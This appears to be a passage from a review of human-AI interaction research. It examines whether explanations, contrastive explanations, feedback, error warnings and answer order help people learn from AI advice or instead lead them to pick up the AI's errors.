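No audit will find every false reason, so designers also need to present advice in ways that keep users from learning its errors. Researchers have tested AIs that leave out the recommendation, argue against the user's likely answer, or comment on the user's answer. They have also tried warning users that the AI can err and changing whether the user or the AI answers first. Some of these designs improved how well people later did without the AI, but only the researchers who tested warnings checked whether people had learned the AI's errors.

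### What learning from a mistake requires

Errors can be good teaching material. In *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (McLaren, Adams and Mayer, 2015), 390 middle-school pupils learned about decimals with a computer program. Some pupils solved problems and explained their solutions. Others studied solutions that contained errors, and the program prompted them to find, explain and fix each error. Both groups found out whether their work was correct. They did about equally well on a test straight afterwards, but the pupils who had worked on errors did better on a test a week later. An earlier study with 208 pupils found the same pattern.

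These pupils knew something was wrong, had to work out where, and learned whether their correction was right. People who receive a wrong answer from an AI usually have none of this help. When the app calls a hoverfly a wasp, the volunteer first has to notice the label is wrong. Then she has to find the faulty assumption, that banded insects are wasps. Finally, she needs to know the correction, that a hoverfly has one pair of wings and a wasp has two. If she only notices the label is wrong, she may stop trusting the app, but she won't get better at identifying insects.

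The tumour heatmap could help radiologists notice and locate an error, but they had to supply the correction themselves.

### An explanation without a recommendation

Designers can keep people from copying an answer by withholding it. Gajos and Mamykina took this idea from research on navigation (*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, 2022). In that research, people who could see their position on a map found their way equally well with or without turn-by-turn arrows, but they learned more without them.

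Gajos and Mamykina asked people which of two pictured meals contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. People answered the first alone, the second with help and the third alone.

In the first experiment, with 251 people, a simulated AI recommended a meal and stated the relevant fact. In the second, 268 people first chose a meal, then saw the recommendation and the fact, and could change their choice. In the third, 221 people saw only the fact and had to work out which meal it favoured. For comparison, everyone also answered some questions without AI and then saw only whether they were right.

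The researchers measured gains as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{later score} - \text{first score}}{1 - \text{first score}}$$

A rise from 50% to 75% is therefore a gain of 0.5. When a score fell, they divided the drop by the first score instead.

| What people saw | Gain with the AI's help | Gain alone afterwards | Gain alone afterwards, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
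| Recommendation and fact | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and fact | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Fact only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time, but only seeing the fact by itself led people to learn more than they did without AI. The result held in a replication with 270 or 300 people (the paper gives both numbers).

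The gains in the last column don't necessarily mean that people learned anything without AI. Each person saw fewer than three facts per condition on average, and the measure gives more weight to rises than to falls. Going from one right answer out of two to both counts as a gain of 1, but going from both to one counts as a loss of only 0.5. If people get most questions right, chance alone will produce a small positive average. The difference between the last two columns is therefore more informative than either column alone.

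Gajos and Mamykina think that people who already have a recommended answer have little reason to work through the explanation. But people did learn from the same facts when they received them as ordinary feedback. In each experiment, people also answered some questions alone, learned whether they were right and then read the fact. Their later gains were between 0.320 and 0.354, about as large as with the fact alone. These people knew for certain when they had made a mistake. People who answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation could not be sure, because the instructions said the AI was right most of the time but not always. They may also have read its explanation less carefully because they saw it as optional advice.

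No single experiment compared the fact alone with the fact plus a recommendation, so the main conclusion rests on a comparison between experiments. The first recruited mostly unpaid volunteers and the third mostly paid workers, though the replication of the third used only volunteers. The screens also had green arrows that pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise, which may have made people pay more attention to the explanation when it was alone. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the fact alone than people who don't (0.388 against 0.255), so the design may widen existing differences. The median participant finished in six minutes, so the experiments measured only immediate learning.

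The simulated AI never made a mistake, and Gajos and Mamykina leave open how well the design would work with one that does. That probably depends on whether the mistake is in the recommendation or the explanation. Suppose the app wrongly identifies a hoverfly as a wasp but correctly explains that wasps have two pairs of wings. If it shows only the explanation, the volunteer counts one pair and rules out a wasp, because leaving out the recommendation has removed the only error. If the app instead gives the false rule that all banded insects are wasps, she will apply it and reach the wrong answer herself. The extra thought that helps people remember true facts could also help them remember false ones, and they may find it harder to give up a conclusion they drew themselves than a recommendation they copied.

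The design also requires explanations that people can use to work out an answer. The fact about avocados is enough to choose between two meals, but a beginner can't identify an insect from a highlighted patch on its abdomen.

### Explaining why the user's likely answer is wrong

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's answer without considering what the user already believes. A volunteer who thinks that all banded insects are wasps may read that hoverflies have short antennae and still not see what is wrong with her rule. A contrastive explanation compares the AI's answer with the user's likely answer: many people would call this insect a wasp because of its bands, but a wasp has two pairs of wings and this insect has one.

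To write such an explanation, the system has to know or guess what the user would answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that guesses. Participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictitious people such as Natalie, who is 62 and inactive, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The system told participants that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that pilates was better because it would also improve her flexibility.

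The system gave every exercise a score for every person:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = w \cdot g(x, y)$$

Here *g* lists how well exercise *y* suits person *x* in intensity, goals and preferences, and *w* is the weight of each. The researchers estimated one set of weights from an exercise scientist's choices and another from those of lay people who had done the task online without help. The system used the expert's weights to make the AI's correct recommendations. It used the lay weights to predict the user's answer, taking the highest-scoring exercise other than the expert's choice. It then used the expert's weights to find where the two exercises differed, and GPT-4, which had not made the recommendation, turned the differences into a written explanation.

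In the experiment, 628 participants first chose exercises for five fictitious people without help, then for 14 with one kind of support, and finally for five more without help. The AI was right about ten of the 14. The researchers adjusted all the figures in the table for differences in the pre-test.

| Support | Right alone afterwards | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 32% | – |
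| Reasons for the AI's answer only | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the user's own answer, given first | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted answer did better afterwards than people who saw only reasons for the AI's answer. The difference was eight percentage points, less than half a question out of five, but it remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = .02). The evidence that the quality of the prediction mattered is weaker, because the difference between using a predicted answer and a random one was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .09). The system predicted what people choose on average, and Buçinca and colleagues expect a model of each user to work better.

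The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable because the researchers excluded participants only from the groups with AI. They removed anyone who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time. Removing these weak or careless participants could make the AI look more helpful than it was, but it should affect the comparison between two kinds of explanation much less.

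Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance, perhaps because they compared two wrong answers when the AI was wrong. The researchers had the AI recommend the wrong exercise that lay people were most likely to choose, and the explanation compared it with the next most likely wrong exercise. Participants chose the right exercise in 14% of these cases, while people without AI did so in 29% of the same cases. That 15-point difference is a better measure of the harm than the 58% who followed the advice, since some of them would have made the same mistake without it.

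Each wrong recommendation thus gave participants a reason to believe a common misconception. Their total score still rose because they saw ten right recommendations and only four wrong ones, but the researchers did not separately test choices where that misconception leads to the wrong exercise. A low-performing AI would also give users fewer good explanations to make up for the bad ones.

The predicted answer in this experiment was always wrong, so the contrast with it never gave participants reasons to reject a right answer. In ordinary use it sometimes would. If the volunteer correctly thinks an insect is a hoverfly and the app identifies it as a wasp, a contrastive explanation will give her reasons to change her mind. Something like this may have happened to participants who gave their answer first. Earlier research had found that answering first makes people less likely to follow wrong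 advice, but this group followed it as often as the others. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first.

They recommend contrastive explanations when the AI is confident, and for people who like to consider several points of view. With the predicted contrast, participants who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so users' own impressions would be a poor guide to whom the design helps.

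### Explained feedback after the user's answer

An AI can also comment on a decision after the user has made it. The user can't copy its answer, but she can compare it with her own and use what she learns on the next case. In *Tell me more, tell me more*, Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024) tested this with 573 people who had to say whether street photographs came from Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each choice, everyone saw which city the AI would have picked. About half also saw the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the AI, such as the red bricks typical of Hamburg.

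The researchers counted how many of ten photographs each person got right and asked people at the end how much they had learned. They gave no separate post-test. The score measures people's own choices, because they saw the AI's answer only after choosing, but it includes the first photograph, which they judged before any feedback.

Explanations seemed to make less difference to people with more prior knowledge. Förster and colleagues counted anyone who had visited Germany or Israel as more knowledgeable. Among the 233 people who had visited neither country, those who saw explanations rated the feedback 0.29 standard deviations more informative. People who found the feedback more informative also said they had learned more. Among the 340 who had visited at least one of the countries, explanations barely changed how informative the feedback seemed (0.03 standard deviations), perhaps because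 the explanations pointed out things these people already knew.

Explanations had a small effect on actual scores, and it was similar in both groups. The published coefficients imply that explanations raised scores by about 0.13 standard deviations among less knowledgeable people and 0.18 among more knowledgeable ones. The larger figure is about a third of a photograph out of ten, and neither effect was significant at the 5% level. It is also unclear whether informative feedback led to better scores, because people rated the feedback after all ten rounds, and those who had done well may have rated it more highly for that reason.

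How much people felt they had learned was almost unrelated to their scores (a correlation of 0.06). Explanations therefore made beginners feel they had learned more than their results justified. That feeling could be harmful when the feedback is wrong, because people who think they are learning have little reason to check the feedback.

The AI was right about 88% of photographs in testing, so the average participant probably saw one or two wrong answers in ten rounds. Participants never found out the true city, even when the AI was wrong. Someone who correctly chose Hamburg might have seen "Berlin" with the red bricks highlighted, and learned to treat red bricks as a sign of Berlin. Förster and colleagues did not analyse the wrong feedback separately, and suggest that future research study its effects on learning.

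A low-performing AI would often give wrong feedback. Suppose the volunteer and the app each name 60 of 100 insects correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The app will then contradict her on 24 insects that she named correctly. Both will be wrong on another 16, and the app may repeat her mistake and seem to confirm it. In the meal experiments, the people who learned from feedback received feedback that was always right.

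### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

A warning is the easiest of these designs to add, since it requires only a sentence before the work begins. It prompts users to look for errors but doesn't help them find any. The three experiments in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reused the tissue-sample task, in which the AI is always wrong about one kind of sample. As before, people were tested on that kind after the AI was gone.

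In the first experiment, 175 students either read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third also included people who read the warning but worked without AI. The table shows error rates on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

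| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI | Errors alone afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI | 4% | 6% |

The two messages in the first experiment state the same fact. People who read the one that mentioned mistakes made fewer errors, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than people who had read nothing, and only in the second half of the work with the AI. By then, people without the warning had begun to follow more of the AI's wrong labels, while those with the warning had not.

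The results for unaided work are less clear than the paper's conclusions suggest. In the first and third experiments, warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly once the AI was gone. Vicente and Matute point out that in the third experiment, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. But this doesn't show that the warning worked, because the nine-point gap between warned and unwarned people could be due to chance. It also doesn't show that warned people were unharmed, since their error rate was more than twice that of people who had never used the AI.

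The three experiments provide stronger evidence together than separately. Combining their published averages, weighted by precision, gives a reduction of about 12 points in unaided errors, with a standard error of about three. That result would be very unlikely if warnings had no effect. Because the combination treats the "20% wrong" message and the general warning as equivalent, it shows that warnings of this kind helped but not which wording is best.

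In the third experiment, people who were warned accepted almost as many wrong labels as people who weren't (32% against 35%), but made fewer errors afterwards. The warned group may have copied labels without adopting the rule behind them. If so, the warning reduced false learning more than overreliance, but a nine-point gap with a standard error of almost five is too uncertain to establish this.

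The warnings did not clearly stop people from extending the AI's error to new cases. On samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, people who had read the "20% wrong" warning chose the AI's mistaken category 45% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had read no warning. In the second experiment, the figures were 59% with the warning and 66% without. Neither difference was significant.

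Warned participants made about as few errors as the others when the AI was right, so the warning did not make them reject good advice. But they already knew the rule and could check each label against the picture, so they needed no further help to notice, locate and correct an error. The insect volunteer could not check labels this way on her first day, so a warning might make her doubt every label equally and discard good advice along with bad.

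### Answering before or after the advice

When users answer before they see the AI's advice, they can't simply copy it. Buçinca and colleagues report that their earlier study, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that such designs reduced overreliance, although people liked them less. Similarly, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases and found that wrong advice from a supposed AI lowered their accuracy most when they saw it before making their own judgement.

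In contrast, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, found that doctors were more accurate when the AI answered first. Twelve radiologists assessed 240 MRI scans of knees with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In a separate study, 44 cardiology residents and specialists used a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time to diagnose 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The table shows the doctors' accuracy.

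| Task and readers | Alone | Own answer first | AI first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee scans, less expert | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee scans, more expert | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| Knee scans with heatmap, less expert | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee scans with heatmap, more expert | 81% | 80% | 86% |
| ECGs, novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECGs, experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |

On the knee scans, the AI-first advantage appeared only in cases with a heatmap. Without one, radiologists who answered first did as well or slightly better. Radiologists did poorly when they answered first and then saw a heatmap, and the less expert ones ended up less accurate than they were without AI. With only 12 radiologists, none of the comparisons between particular combinations was significant.

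The difference on ECGs is much larger, but different people worked in each order, and those who saw the AI's answer first never gave a diagnosis alone. The researchers matched the two groups for expertise but could not check that they started out equally accurate. If they were, the readers who saw the AI's answer first did more than copy it. Copying every answer would have made them right 70% of the time. They were right 82% of the time, so even if they accepted all the AI's correct answers, they must have solved at least 40% of the cases it got wrong.

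Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors who have committed to a diagnosis defend it, even against good advice. Novices who answered first scored only 63% on the ECGs, less than they would have achieved by copying the advice. These results are compatible with those of Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and Agudo and colleagues, who studied wrong advice, because the same stubbornness protects people when the advice is wrong.

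Whether users decide more accurately by seeing the AI's answer first or by answering first themselves depends largely on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the volunteer is right 60% of the time alone, and copies the app's label if she sees it first. If she answers first, she switches to the app's label in half of the cases where they disagree, so her final accuracy is halfway between 60% and the app's accuracy. If the app is right 80% of the time, she is right 80% of the time by copying and 70% by answering first. If the app is right 40% of the time, those figures are 40% and 50%.

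Learning, however, depends on whether the volunteer finds out that her own rule is wrong. If she copies an app that is 80% accurate, she may keep good records all summer and still be unable to identify a hoverfly. If she answers before seeing the app's answer, she can look again at each insect they disagree on, though she will sometimes keep the wrong answer and her records will be less accurate. Seeing the app's answer first could therefore give the best records now but leave her less able to work alone later.

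However, the evidence that people learn from answering first is weak. In the meal experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, people who answered first learned no more than people without AI. In the exercise experiment, they did not score significantly higher afterwards than people who saw the AI's answer immediately. Cabitza and colleagues did not test doctors without the AI afterwards, so their results concern only accuracy. When the volunteer and the app disagree, she knows that one of them is wrong but not which, and she may still need an entomologist or a field guide to find out.

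Having users answer before they see the AI's advice also tests what they can do alone. Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend that hospitals have doctors answer first when introducing an AI and at regular intervals afterwards, to check for deskilling and automation bias. To detect false learning too, a hospital would have to compare these first answers with confirmed diagnoses on the kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. In the insect survey, an entomologist could check a sample of the volunteer's first answers every few weeks. If the volunteer was mistaking more and more hoverflies for wasps, the entomologist could correct her rule before she taught it to anyone else.
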